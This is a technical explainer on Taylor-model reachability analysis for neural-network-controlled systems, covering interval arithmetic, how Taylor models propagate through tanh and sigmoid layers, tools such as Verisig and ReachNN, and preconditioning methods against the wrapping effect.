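# Taylor-model reachability analysis for neural network controllers: preconditioning, shrink wrapping and parallel implementation

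## What is being computed, and what is a Taylor model?

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of initial states. Control engineers use it to prove that a machine never enters an unsafe state, and since the late 2010s researchers have extended it to machines controlled by neural networks. One family of methods represents the sets of states with Taylor models, each of which pairs a polynomial with an error interval.

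### The closed loop and the question about it

The physical machine, or plant, follows the differential equations ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the control input, such as a steering angle. The controller is a trained neural network with fixed weights. Once per control step, which is a fixed time interval, the network receives the state or some measurement of it and outputs a value of u that stays constant until the next step. The plant and the network together form the closed loop.

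Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues test their verification tool on ten such loops in *Verisig 2.0* (2021). In one, a small racing car steers using a laser scan of 21 distances, and the task is to prove that it does not crash. A much simpler one has two state variables and the equations ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u·x₂² − x₁. It starts with x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6, and the task is to prove that every trajectory from that box reaches a goal region with x₁ between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.3. Some of the plants are hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of differential equations.

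Simulating a loop like this can show that it is unsafe, if a trajectory ends in a crash, but cannot prove that it is safe. Even a tiny box of starting states contains infinitely many, and simulations prove nothing about the ones they don't sample. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, rule out sampling as a source of formal guarantees for this reason. The gap is more worrying with neural networks, because a small change in input can change their output drastically. Ordinary differential equation solvers also return only approximate values, so even the sampled trajectories contain some error without a proven bound.

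The reachable set cannot be computed exactly in general. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it reaches a given set of states, even if the plant only copies the network's output into the next state. The proof builds a network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line of its program if a counter is zero. Three state variables hold the line number and the two counters, so running the loop runs the program. The loop reaches the last line exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether that happens for all such machines. The proof needs only six hidden layers, integer weights and a single starting state.

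The theorem concerns ReLU networks (whose neurons output the larger of zero and their input) in discrete time over an unlimited number of steps, whereas verification tools usually analyze only a fixed number of control steps. Over a fixed horizon, the difficulty comes more from the plant. Iraky and Sogokon (2026), in *TERA*, note that exact reachable sets are computable only for some special classes of linear systems. *ReachNN* (2019) also traces undecidability to the plant, because a closed loop containing a network is at least as expressive as a nonlinear continuous system, for which the general problem is already undecidable.

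Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually larger than it. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it lies inside the goal region at some moment, every trajectory is in the goal region at that moment. Neither converse holds. When the over-approximation touches the unsafe set, the unsafe states in it may be reachable or may be part of the excess, so the tool has to answer Unknown. Most work in this field therefore aims to keep the excess small.

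### Interval arithmetic and how it fails

The oldest way to compute guaranteed bounds is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore applied to differential equations in the 1960s. Each quantity becomes an interval, and each operation returns an interval that holds every possible result:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] · [c, d] = [smallest, largest] of the four products ac, ad, bc, bd

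A computer rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the bounds are always valid despite rounding errors. However, they can be far too wide, for two reasons.

One is the dependency problem. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and compute x − x. The answer is 0 for every x, but the subtraction rule gives [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2] because it lets the two occurrences of x take different values. The result therefore depends on how one writes the formula. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example of x/(1 + x) for x in [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic returns [1/3, 1], while the equivalent expression 1 − 1/(1 + x), in which x occurs once, returns the exact range [1/2, 2/3].

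Feedback control does something very similar to subtracting a number from itself at every control step. Take a plant with the single equation ẋ = u, a control step of one second, and a controller that outputs −x. After one second the state is x − x = 0, whatever the starting value. Interval arithmetic does not track the dependence of u on x, so from the initial interval [−1, 1] it returns [−2, 2] after the first step and [−4, 4] after the second. After ten steps the bound is ±1024, although every real trajectory has been at zero since the first step.

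The other failure, the wrapping effect, arises even when no variable occurs twice. A box is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate, so its sides are parallel to the axes. If a square box with side 1 is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the result has side √2 and twice the area. If the next step turns that larger box by another 45 degrees, the side grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box has side (√2)⁸ = 16 and 256 times the area.

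Smaller steps make this worse. A turn by an angle α (up to 90 degrees) multiplies the side by cos α + sin α, which Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, derives as the growth rate of the error bound under a rotation. A full turn in steps of one degree multiplies the side by about 480, and the full-turn factor approaches e^(2π), roughly 535, as the steps shrink towards zero. Such rotation is common in practice because oscillating systems move through their state space this way. Moore's own example was the pair ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁, which is the two-variable benchmark above with zero control input.

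### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial over a bounded domain and I is an interval, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the domain. The interval I, called the remainder, bounds the polynomial's error. Ivanov and colleagues also require the derivatives of p to match those of f at the centre of the domain, up to the degree of p, as in a Taylor expansion. The guarantee does not depend on this condition, and Wang and colleagues note that any polynomial approximation works if the remainder covers its error.

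It is convenient to let every variable run over [−1, 1], so that the domain is [−1, 1]ⁿ for n variables. A box takes this form at once, as midpoint plus half-width times a new variable. The starting box of the two-variable benchmark becomes

x₁ = 0.85 + 0.05 z₁, x₂ = 0.55 + 0.05 z₂, with z₁ and z₂ in [−1, 1]

and a remainder of zero. The symbols z₁ and z₂ name the starting state, and later Taylor models express later states as polynomials in the same symbols.

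This fixes both failures in the polynomial part. If x = z, then x − x = z − z = 0, because the terms cancel before any bound is computed. Rotating the square (z₁, z₂) by 45 degrees gives ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₂ − z₁)/√2), which describes the rotated square without enclosing it in a box. After eight such rotations, the coefficients return to their original values. Higher-degree polynomials can also describe curved and non-convex sets, which nonlinear plants tend to produce and which even tilted boxes enclose poorly.

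Addition works part by part:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)

For multiplication, write the two functions as p₁ + e₁ and p₂ + e₂, with errors e₁ in I₁ and e₂ in I₂. Their product is p₁p₂ + p₁e₂ + p₂e₁ + e₁e₂. The first term is a polynomial and stays one. The other three go into the remainder, with interval bounds in place of the polynomials:

(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂)

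where Int(p) is an interval bound of p over the domain. Left alone, the degree of the polynomials would rise with every multiplication. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients, which is 210 for degree 4 in six variables and 1,820 for degree 4 in twelve. Tools therefore fix an order k and cut off all terms of higher degree. To keep the guarantee they add an interval bound of the discarded terms to the remainder, as Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015), in *Flow\* 1.2*, set out.

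Suppose we multiply two Taylor models in a single variable x in [−1, 1]. The first is 2 + x with remainder [−0.1, 0.1], and the second is 1 − x with remainder [−0.2, 0.2].

- The polynomials multiply to 2 − x − x².
- Over the domain, 2 + x has the bound [1, 3] and 1 − x has the bound [0, 2].
- Int(p₁)·I₂ = [1, 3]·[−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.6, 0.6].
- Int(p₂)·I₁ = [0, 2]·[−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.2, 0.2].
- I₁·I₂ = [−0.02, 0.02].

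At order 2, the result is 2 − x − x² with remainder [−0.82, 0.82]. Truncating to order 1 moves the term −x² into the remainder. This term lies in [−1, 0], so the result is 2 − x with remainder [−1.82, 0.82].

Bounding the order-2 result term by term gives [−0.82, 3.82]. Plain interval arithmetic multiplies [0.9, 3.1] by [−0.2, 2.2] and gives [−0.62, 6.82], which is much wider because it does not account for one factor being small when the other is large. The inputs had remainders of width 0.2 and 0.4, but the output's remainder has width 1.64 even before any truncation. Most of that width comes from Int(p₁)·I₂, the second input's remainder multiplied by the bound on the first polynomial. A loose bound Int(p) therefore widens the remainder, and preconditioning, a change of coordinates before the next computation, can tighten that bound.

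According to Neumaier, Oscar Lanford invented forms like Taylor models around 1980 and used a version of them in the first proof of the Feigenbaum conjecture about the onset of chaos, which was done by computer. Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Hans Koch and Peter Wittwer published the arithmetic in full detail in 1984. Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and their group independently developed a slightly different version and popularized it from 1996 under the name "Taylor models", using software they had designed for particle-beam physics. Their best-known early result was a verified computation of an asteroid's path through the solar system.

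Berz once spoke of a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect", a claim Neumaier called unfounded. The arithmetic supports Neumaier, because the remainder is still an interval. Subtracting a Taylor model from itself cancels the polynomial but leaves a remainder of I − I, which is twice as wide as I. Repeatedly rotating a pair of Taylor models by 45 degrees widens their remainders by a factor of √2 each time, just as it does with boxes. Taylor models confine both problems to the remainder, which starts out very small, perhaps no larger than a rounding error, but exponential growth over many steps can still make it large. Neumaier attributes the small amount of wrapping in the asteroid computation partly to shrink wrapping, a separate technique that absorbs the remainder into the polynomial.

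### Through the plant and around the loop

To carry a Taylor model through a differential equation, tools rewrite ẋ = f(x, u) as an integral equation, in which the state at time t equals the starting state plus the integral of f along the trajectory. Picard iteration substitutes a guess for the trajectory into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. When the guesses are polynomials, each pass is a mechanical calculation that determines more terms of the Taylor expansion.

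Neher and colleagues work through the system ẋ = y, ẏ = x², starting from x = 1 + a and y = −1 + b, with a and b in [−0.05, 0.05]. The first approximation holds x and y constant at their starting values. One iteration gives x = 1 + a + (b − 1)t and y = −1 + b + (1 + a)²t. After three iterations, with terms above third order dropped, the polynomial for x at t = 0.1 is 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b.

That polynomial only approximates the solution until it has a remainder interval that bounds the error. Flow*, a tool for hybrid systems first released in 2013, which Verisig 2.0 uses for the plant, starts from the user's estimate of this interval. It applies the Picard step to the polynomial plus the interval and checks whether the resulting remainder fits inside the estimate. If it does, Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the polynomial plus the remainder contains the true solution, and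 further passes can shrink the interval. If it does not, the estimate has to be larger or the time step shorter. Chen and colleagues identify evaluating the remainder as the most time-consuming part of the algorithm. The result, called a flowpipe, covers the whole time step and not just its end, so the analysis cannot miss a collision between two readings of the controller.

In the example, the remainder for x is about [−0.00005, 0.00008] after the first time step of 0.1 and about [−0.00011, 0.00017] after the second. Its width more than doubles in one step, even though the problem is smooth and has only two variables. The remainder can never get narrower in this basic form of the method. Neher and colleagues write that it often grows exponentially until the computation breaks down, and they judge the basic form not very useful in practice.

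The closed-loop computation alternates between the network and the plant. In the cycle Wang and colleagues describe, the tool starts with a set that contains every possible state at the beginning of a control step and encloses all the outputs the network can produce from it. It then holds these outputs constant as inputs to the plant and computes flowpipes to the end of the control step, which may contain many integration steps. The next cycle starts from the set reached at that point. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses the same structure for continuous-time plants, with a fixed number of short integration steps between network evaluations.

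The accuracy of the analysis depends heavily on the form in which the network's output reaches the plant. Many tools pass on only its range, an interval for each control input. This is simple and lets developers combine existing software for networks with existing software for differential equations, but it loses the dependence of the input on the state, as in the example of the controller that outputs −x. The alternative is to propagate the Taylor model itself through the network, replacing each tanh or sigmoid function with its own Taylor expansion and a remainder, so that u is a polynomial in the same symbols as the state. The plant ẋ = u then starts from x = z with u held at −z, and after one second its state is z − z = 0, plus any remainder added by the network step. Wang and colleagues find that methods of this second kind often give more accurate flowpipes and can handle larger initial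 sets and longer horizons. They take more computing time, because polynomials in many variables are slow to multiply.

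## How does a Taylor model pass through a tanh or sigmoid network?

A Taylor model can pass through a fully connected network one layer at a time, in the same order as the network's computation. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies tanh or the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the result, the pre-activation z. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure that Verisig 2.0 later built on in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*.

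### One layer, step by step

The tool starts with a Taylor model that expresses each network input in terms of the initial state. If the inputs are measurements, such as laser distances, the tool first computes their Taylor models from those of the state. It then processes each layer in five steps.

1. Apply the weights and the bias. If input j has the Taylor model (pⱼ, Iⱼ), the pre-activation z = w₁y₁ + … + wₘyₘ + b has the polynomial w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ + b and the remainder w₁I₁ + … + wₘIₘ.
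2. Bound z by an interval [l, u], by bounding the polynomial over its domain and adding the remainder.
3. Expand tanh or sigmoid as a Taylor polynomial around the midpoint a of [l, u].
4. Bound the error of that expansion over [l, u] with Taylor's theorem.
5. Substitute the Taylor model of z into the expansion, using Taylor model arithmetic, add the error from step 4 to the remainder, and truncate the result to the chosen order.

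The interval in step 2 has all the faults of a box, but the tool only uses it to choose the midpoint and to bound the expansion error. The tool still passes a polynomial in the starting state to the next layer. Every neuron's polynomial uses the same variables, so a layer of 200 neurons controlling a two-variable plant produces 200 polynomials, each in only two variables.

### The error of one expansion

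For a second-order expansion of a function f around a, Taylor's theorem states that

f(z) = f(a) + f′(a)(z − a) + ½f″(a)(z − a)² + f‴(ξ)(z − a)³/6

for some point ξ between a and z. Nobody needs to know ξ. If |f‴| is at most M on the whole interval, and the interval has half-width ρ, the last term is at most Mρ³/6.

The derivatives of tanh are easy to bound because they are polynomials in tanh itself. With t = tanh z,

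tanh′ z = 1 − t²

tanh″ z = −2t(1 − t²)

tanh‴ z = −2(1 − t²)(1 − 3t²)

As t² runs from 0 to 1, the third derivative stays between −2 and 2/3, so M = 2 always works. The sigmoid is σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), so its third derivative is tanh‴(z/2)/16, and |σ‴| is at most 2/16 = 1/8.

Take a tanh neuron with pre-activation z = 0.2 + 0.5x, where x lies in [−1, 1], and no incoming remainder. Then z lies in [−0.3, 0.7], the midpoint is 0.2 and the half-width is 0.5. At the midpoint t is 0.1974, the first derivative is 0.9610 and the second is −0.3794. Substituting z − 0.2 = 0.5x gives

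tanh z = 0.1974 + 0.4805x − 0.0474x² + error, with |error| ≤ 0.5³ · 2/6 ≈ 0.042

The actual error ranges from about −0.026 at x = 1 to 0.039 at x = −1, so the bound is fairly tight here. The bound scales with the cube of the half-width of z, so halving the width cuts it eightfold, to about 0.005.

This cubic dependence is a strong reason to divide the starting set into small pieces and verify each one separately. Ivanov and colleagues did so by hand in all four of their case studies, using 11 pieces for the simplest and 40 for a racing car. But halving the width in each of n variables creates 2ⁿ pieces to verify.

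Raising the order can also reduce the error. The fourth derivative of tanh is at most about 4.09 in absolute value, so a third-order expansion of the same neuron has an error of at most 0.5⁴ · 4.09/24 ≈ 0.011. Ivanov and colleagues argue that a high enough order achieves any desired error, but this holds only when the interval is narrow enough. The Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for |z| < π/2 ≈ 1.57. At z = 2, where tanh is 0.96, the polynomials of order 3, 5 and 7 give −0.67, 3.6 and −3.3. For a pre-activation interval as wide as [−2, 2], a higher order therefore makes the enclosure worse, and the tool has to split the set or use a different polynomial.

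A tool can also replace the global bound M = 2 with the largest value of |f‴| on the actual interval. On [1.5, 2.5], |tanh‴| is at most 0.53, which cuts the error bound to about a quarter. Ivanov and colleagues find such bounds by locating the peaks and troughs of the derivative and comparing their positions with the ends of the interval. They do this analytically up to the fourth derivative and use conservative numerical bounds beyond it. The coefficients of the higher derivatives follow the Eulerian numbers, so the tool can look them up in a table.

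The paper's worked example is a sigmoid neuron whose pre-activation lies in [0.094, 0.2768]. The half-width is only 0.0914, so the error of the second-order Taylor expansion is at most 0.000016 in magnitude. Both bounds printed in the paper are negative, which cannot be right because the error is zero at the midpoint and positive below it. The mistake comes from inserting the largest deviation from the midpoint into both bounds. A symmetric interval of ±0.000016 corrects this.

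### What happens to a remainder that is already there

After the first layer, and usually before it, the pre-activation has a remainder of its own. Write z = p + e, where p is the polynomial and e is an unknown error in the interval I. Then z − a = (p − a) + e, and the second-order expansion becomes

f(z) = f(a) + f′(a)(p − a) + ½f″(a)(p − a)² + f′(a)e + f″(a)(p − a)e + ½f″(a)e² + r

where r is the expansion error, which lies in an interval R. The first three terms are the new polynomial. The others contain e or r, so they go into the outgoing remainder:

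J = f′(a)·I + f″(a)·Int(p − a)·I + ½f″(a)·I² + R

Truncation adds a further interval if the new polynomial exceeds the chosen order.

The Verisig 2.0 paper multiplies out the squares in this formula and collects the powers of p. The resulting version has σ″(a) where it should have ½σ″(a), both in front of p² in the polynomial and in front of the remainder terms 2·Int(p)·I + I². The polynomial's constant term does contain the ½, so this looks like a slip in the write-up. Doubling the remainder terms would only widen the enclosure, but a tool that used the printed polynomial would compute the wrong curve.

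Suppose the pre-activation of the neuron above carries a remainder of ±0.01. The term f′(a)·I contributes ±0.0096 and f″(a)·Int(p − a)·I contributes ±0.0019, while the term in I² is negligible. The interval for z also widens slightly, to a half-width of 0.51, which raises the expansion error to 0.044. The total outgoing remainder is about ±0.056.

The inherited part has grown from 0.01 to 0.0115, a factor of 1.15. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the neuron itself cannot enlarge an error in its input, and the growth comes from the method. The Taylor polynomial is steeper than tanh at one end of the interval, and the formula applies that steeper slope everywhere. Multiplying out the squares, as the printed version does, raises the factor to 1.30 through the dependency problem, because the interval I then appears in separate terms.

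For symmetric remainders, the formula gives a simple rule in half-widths. If the polynomial part of z has half-width r and the incoming remainder has half-width ε, the outgoing half-width is at most

(|f′(a)| + |f″(a)|·r)·ε + ½|f″(a)|·ε² + M(r + ε)³/6

Large weights affect every term. Doubling all the weights into a neuron doubles r and ε, so the last term grows eightfold. Wide inputs raise r, which increases both the new error and the factor that multiplies the old error. Depth matters because each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer. If a neuron has 20 inputs, each with weight 0.2 or −0.2 and a remainder of the same width, its pre-activation has a remainder 20 · 0.2 = 4 times as wide. With slopes near 1, three such layers widen a remainder 64 times, and every layer adds its own expansion error. The true errors of the 20 inputs might largely cancel in the sum, but interval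 remainders can't represent that cancellation.

The remainder can grow quickly even across two neurons. Suppose the output of the first neuron, with its remainder of ±0.042, enters a second tanh neuron with no bias. The outgoing remainder is about ±0.10 if the connecting weight is 1 and about ±0.56 if it is 2. Of that 0.56, 0.43 is new expansion error and most of the rest comes from the first neuron's remainder. Cutting the result back to second order adds about another 0.06. The second neuron's true output only ranges from −0.52 to 0.84, so the remainder is already almost as wide as that range.

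A neuron working near saturation instead damps the error it receives, provided its interval is narrow, because the slope of tanh is small there (only 0.07 at a = 2). The sigmoid has smaller derivatives than tanh, but since tanh z = 2σ(2z) − 1, a sigmoid neuron needs doubled weights on both sides to match a tanh neuron, and the error bound is then exactly the same.

In tests of Verisig 2.0 on Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another, Ivanov and colleagues found that the remainder of the car's position grew much faster with a larger network. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the growth also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets, and they leave a rigorous study of network size to future work. The formula is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the experiment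 is.

### From differential equations to Taylor expansions

The first version of the tool did not expand tanh or sigmoid directly. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, started from the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). They turned this into a process in time by defining g(s) = σ(sz) for a fixed pre-activation z. Then

g(0) = ½, dg/ds = z·g(1 − g), g(1) = σ(z)

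A tool can therefore evaluate a sigmoid neuron by starting g at ½ and integrating for one unit of artificial time. For tanh, it starts g at 0 and integrates dg/ds = z(1 − g²).

A whole network becomes a hybrid system this way. Each layer of neurons is a mode with its own differential equations. When the artificial time reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode, computes the new weighted sums and resets every g to ½. The plant's time does not advance while the network is evaluated. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N state variables, two for each neuron in a layer (g and the pre-activation). The translation is exact, and an existing tool such as Flow* can analyze the combined system of network and plant.

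The same paper also considers whether an algorithm can always decide if the network's outputs satisfy a given property, given limits on its inputs. This problem covers one pass through the network, without the plant. For a network with one hidden layer and interval limits on the inputs, the paper proves that the problem is decidable under certain conditions. The proof replaces each input y by a power of e, which turns every neuron into a ratio of polynomials. This reduces the problem to a statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, and Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides all such statements.

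One condition of the theorem is that e^b must be rational for every bias b in the hidden layer. Computers store biases as rational numbers, and e^b is irrational for every nonzero rational b, so only a stored bias of zero satisfies this condition. The theorem therefore seldom applies to an actual network, although it covers others arbitrarily close to it.

With more hidden layers, the exponentials no longer disappear. Ivanov and colleagues show that the question is still decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. They also show that it is "δ-decidable", meaning it becomes decidable once every constraint is relaxed by a small rational amount δ. These results do not conflict with Schilling and Zimmermann's undecidability theorem, because that theorem concerns a closed loop running for an unlimited number of steps. The results have little effect on practice,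 since Verisig computes over-approximations and does not use Tarski's procedure.

The integration was the practical weakness, because Flow* had to solve a differential equation for every neuron at every control step, using many small time steps that each added to the remainder. The 2020 paper replaced this with a single Taylor expansion per neuron and a formula for the error bound. Ivanov and colleagues report that the new version verified the same properties roughly ten times faster, and that a cruise-control case took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. The gain was smaller for a quadrotor, where the plant took up more of the computation. The remainders at the network's output also became much smaller for both Mountain Car and cruise control. As in the older version, computing time grew only linearly with the number of layers.

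They also compared both versions with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This method encloses each sigmoid between piecewise linear functions, with about 100 pieces and an error of around 10⁻⁴ per neuron. It matched the Taylor models on small networks, but on the cruise-control network its error was ten times as large and most runs took over an hour. The comparison somewhat favours the Taylor models, because their error is only the remainder, which leaves out any slack in bounding the polynomial, while the linear program's error is the distance between the computed output range and the range found by sampling.

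### Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

Instead of going through the layers, one can treat the network as a single function, evaluate it at many points and fit a polynomial to the results. The network then contributes only one error interval, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. The difficulty is proving that this interval also bounds the error between the sampled points.

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, fit a polynomial to samples of the network by least-squares regression. To prove an error bound, they approximate the polynomial by linear pieces, to within a known tolerance, then use a mixed-integer linear program to find the largest and smallest difference between the network and those pieces. The sum of the two errors is a valid remainder, however poorly the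 samples were chosen.

One of their examples is a controller with 300 neurons for a motor-driven rotating mass, a plant with four state variables. Over a box with sides of 0.1, a quadratic polynomial with 15 coefficients matches the network to within 0.018. All its quadratic coefficients are below 0.001, so the network is almost linear on this box. From a smaller starting box, the analysis completed all 20 control steps when it passed the polynomial to the plant, but broke down after two when it passed only the range of the network's output.

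*ReachNN* relies more heavily on sampling. It constructs a Bernstein polynomial from the network's values on a grid and bounds the error with a second, finer grid. The bound uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The tool measures the gap between network and polynomial at the centre of each cell of the finer grid. Neither function can change much within a cell, so the largest measured gap plus an allowance for that change bounds the error over the whole input box.

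To keep the allowance below a tolerance δ in a box with m inputs and sides of length s, the grid needs about L·s·√m/δ cells along each side. The total is that number to the power m. For L = 5, s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the count is

- about 5,000 cells for 2 inputs,
- 100 million cells for 4 inputs,
- about 4 · 10⁴⁹ cells for 21 inputs, the number of laser distances the racing car's network reads.

Constructing the polynomial has the same problem. A Bernstein polynomial with even degree 1 in each of 21 inputs needs 2²¹ (about two million) evaluations of the network. *ReachNN* states that its polynomials grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and attributes its long running times mainly to the samples needed for the error bound.

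A network with a large Lipschitz constant needs an even finer grid. For a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables, *ReachNN* computed a Lipschitz bound of 874.5 for one controller, and the error became too large by the tenth control step. Its developers then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. The bound fell to 14.7 and the over-approximation became much tighter. For the same error tolerance, the first network would need about 60 times as many cells along each of the four dimensions, or about 12 million times as many in total. After retraining, the verified controller is no longer the original one.

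Ivanov and colleagues write in the Verisig 2.0 paper that sampling-based methods cannot handle higher-dimensional problems because they cannot sample densely enough. This describes *ReachNN* well but is too broad for Dutta and colleagues' regression method. They split their polynomial into a sum of polynomials in two or three variables each, which keeps the number of linear pieces manageable, and they analyze a quadrotor with 17 state variables. However, their starting box for the quadrotor is at most 0.01 wide, and they name large starting sets as a main limitation because these require either high-degree polynomials or large error intervals. The time their optimization step takes can also grow exponentially with the size of the network.

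Propagation through the layers avoids the grid because it uses the known formula of each neuron. For the racing car, it represents each of the 21 distances as a polynomial in the car's few state variables. However, the remainder grows from layer to layer, and the method only applies to activation functions with a usable Taylor expansion. *ReachNN* accepts any network with a Lipschitz constant, including ones that mix ReLU and tanh neurons.

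### Why plain Taylor expansion excludes ReLU

When the interval for z lies entirely on one side of zero, a ReLU neuron is linear on it (its output is either 0 or z) and needs no approximation. When the interval contains zero, Taylor's theorem does not apply, because it requires derivatives throughout the interval and the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

For ReLU with z in [−0.3, 0.7], the Taylor expansion around the midpoint 0.2 is z. At z = −0.3 the true output is 0, so the expansion is off by 0.3. Raising the order does not help, because all higher derivatives at the midpoint are zero. Halving the interval around zero halves the error, whereas for tanh it cuts the error of a second-order expansion by a factor of eight.

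*ReachNN* concludes from this that Taylor models cannot handle ReLU networks. That is true of Taylor expansions, but Taylor models in the broader sense can use any polynomial with a valid remainder. On the same interval, the line 0.105 + 0.7z stays within 0.105 of the ReLU function, so it forms a valid Taylor model with a remainder of ±0.105. *ReachNN* also says that Taylor models have no theoretical error bound, but Taylor's theorem gives one for tanh and sigmoid networks.

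In their 2020 paper, Ivanov and colleagues leave ReLU to future work. They suggest replacing it with a smooth function of similar shape, such as Swish, and then applying the same method. The resulting proof would hold for the smoothed network, and would cover the original only if the remainder also included the difference between the two functions.

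## What does preconditioning do to the error?

Preconditioning rewrites a Taylor model in new coordinates before the next computation, so that its remainder grows more slowly. Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz developed it in the early 2000s for differential equations, where a computation can take thousands of steps. Verisig 2.0 uses it inside the neural network, where a computation passes through only a few layers. This difference affects how much preconditioning can help.

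### Two maps instead of one

Instead of writing the current state directly in the symbols for the starting state, Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, write it as a composition of two Taylor models:

(P_l + I_l) ∘ (P_r + I_r)

The right factor, or inner map, takes the starting symbols to intermediate coordinates. The left factor, or outer map, takes those coordinates to the current state.

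To advance the solution by one time step, the solver integrates only the left factor. This is sound because the system's future depends only on its present state. The solver then rebuilds both factors, keeping a constant and a well-chosen matrix on the left and moving everything else, including the new remainder, to the right. The columns of the matrix act as axes that turn with the solution set. The solver stores the accumulated error along these axes instead of enclosing it at each step in a box aligned with the original axes.

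Neher and colleagues carry this out for the system ẋ = y, ẏ = x² that served earlier as an example of Picard iteration. With the starting symbols rescaled to [−1, 1], the linear part of the solution after the first step is

[[0.0505, 0.0050], [0.0095, 0.0505]]

QR preconditioning splits the matrix of linear coefficients into a product QR. Q is orthonormal, so its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and here it is a rotation by about 11 degrees. R is upper triangular, with zeros below the diagonal. The new left factor consists of the constant and Q. The right factor contains R, along with the quadratic term and the remainder, both multiplied by Qᵀ, the inverse of Q.

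The solver must also rescale the two factors before the next step. The right factor only takes values up to about ±0.066 in one coordinate and ±0.049 in the other, but the left factor is defined on all of [−1, 1]². The solver integrates only the left factor, so without rescaling it would start from a set 15 to 20 times too wide. It therefore multiplies the left factor by a diagonal matrix with entries 0.066 and 0.049, and the right factor by the inverse, so that the right factor's values nearly fill [−1, 1]². If those values went outside [−1, 1]², the integration would miss some real states and prove nothing, which is worse than starting from a set that is too wide.

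Preconditioning makes the result worse at first. After two steps, the remainder for x is about [−0.00035, 0.00041], compared with [−0.00011, 0.00017] for the basic method. Much of the extra width comes from multiplying the remainder by Qᵀ and then by Q when the factors are recombined, because each multiplication encloses a rotated box in a new one. After the first step, the two multiplications nearly double the width of the remainder for x. The solver can continue without recombining the factors, and Neher and colleagues recombine them only to display the result. They find that the advantage of preconditioning appears only after several steps.

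### Which axes to use

The choice of matrix is easiest to compare on a linear system, where one time step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix T. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, write the growth of the error as

r_new = (B_new⁻¹ · T · B_old) · r_old + B_new⁻¹ · e

The columns of B are the axes, r is the interval error measured along them, and e is the error the latest step added. The solver multiplies the matrices in brackets together before applying the product to an interval. The matrices partly cancel, so the error grows only by what remains.

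If B is always the identity matrix, nothing cancels, and the error suffers the full wrapping effect.

The parallelepiped method sets B_new = T · B_old, so the axes move exactly as the solution set does. The bracket becomes the identity, and the old error does not grow. This works very well for pure rotations but fails when T shrinks some directions faster than others, because repeated multiplication then turns all the axes towards the direction that shrinks most slowly. Suppose the axes have become (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), and the next step adds an error of ±ε in each of the original coordinates. A vertical error of ε equals 1,000ε times the second axis minus 1,000ε times the first. The smallest enclosure along these axes therefore reaches ±2,001ε horizontally.

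The QR method keeps the direction of the first axis and makes the others perpendicular to it. In the same example, the axes become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new error stays at ±ε. Rudolf Lohner introduced the method for interval solvers in the 1980s. It multiplies the old error by R, which spreads the error from one axis to another, but it never inverts a nearly singular matrix. When the eigenvalues of T differ in magnitude, the diagonal entries of R approach those magnitudes in the long run, so the error grows at about the natural rate of the system. Lohner also sorted the columns by length, longest first, to reduce the excess. Even so, Nedialkov and colleagues mention an example by Wolfgang Kühn on which the QR method fails badly.

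Makino and Berz's blunting method is a compromise between the parallelepiped and QR methods. It adds a multiple of the corresponding QR axis to each parallelepiped axis, which pulls that axis away from those before it. With a multiple of 1, the axis (1, 0.001) becomes (1, 1.001), about 45 degrees from its neighbour. A small multiple gives nearly the parallelepiped method and a large one nearly the QR method.

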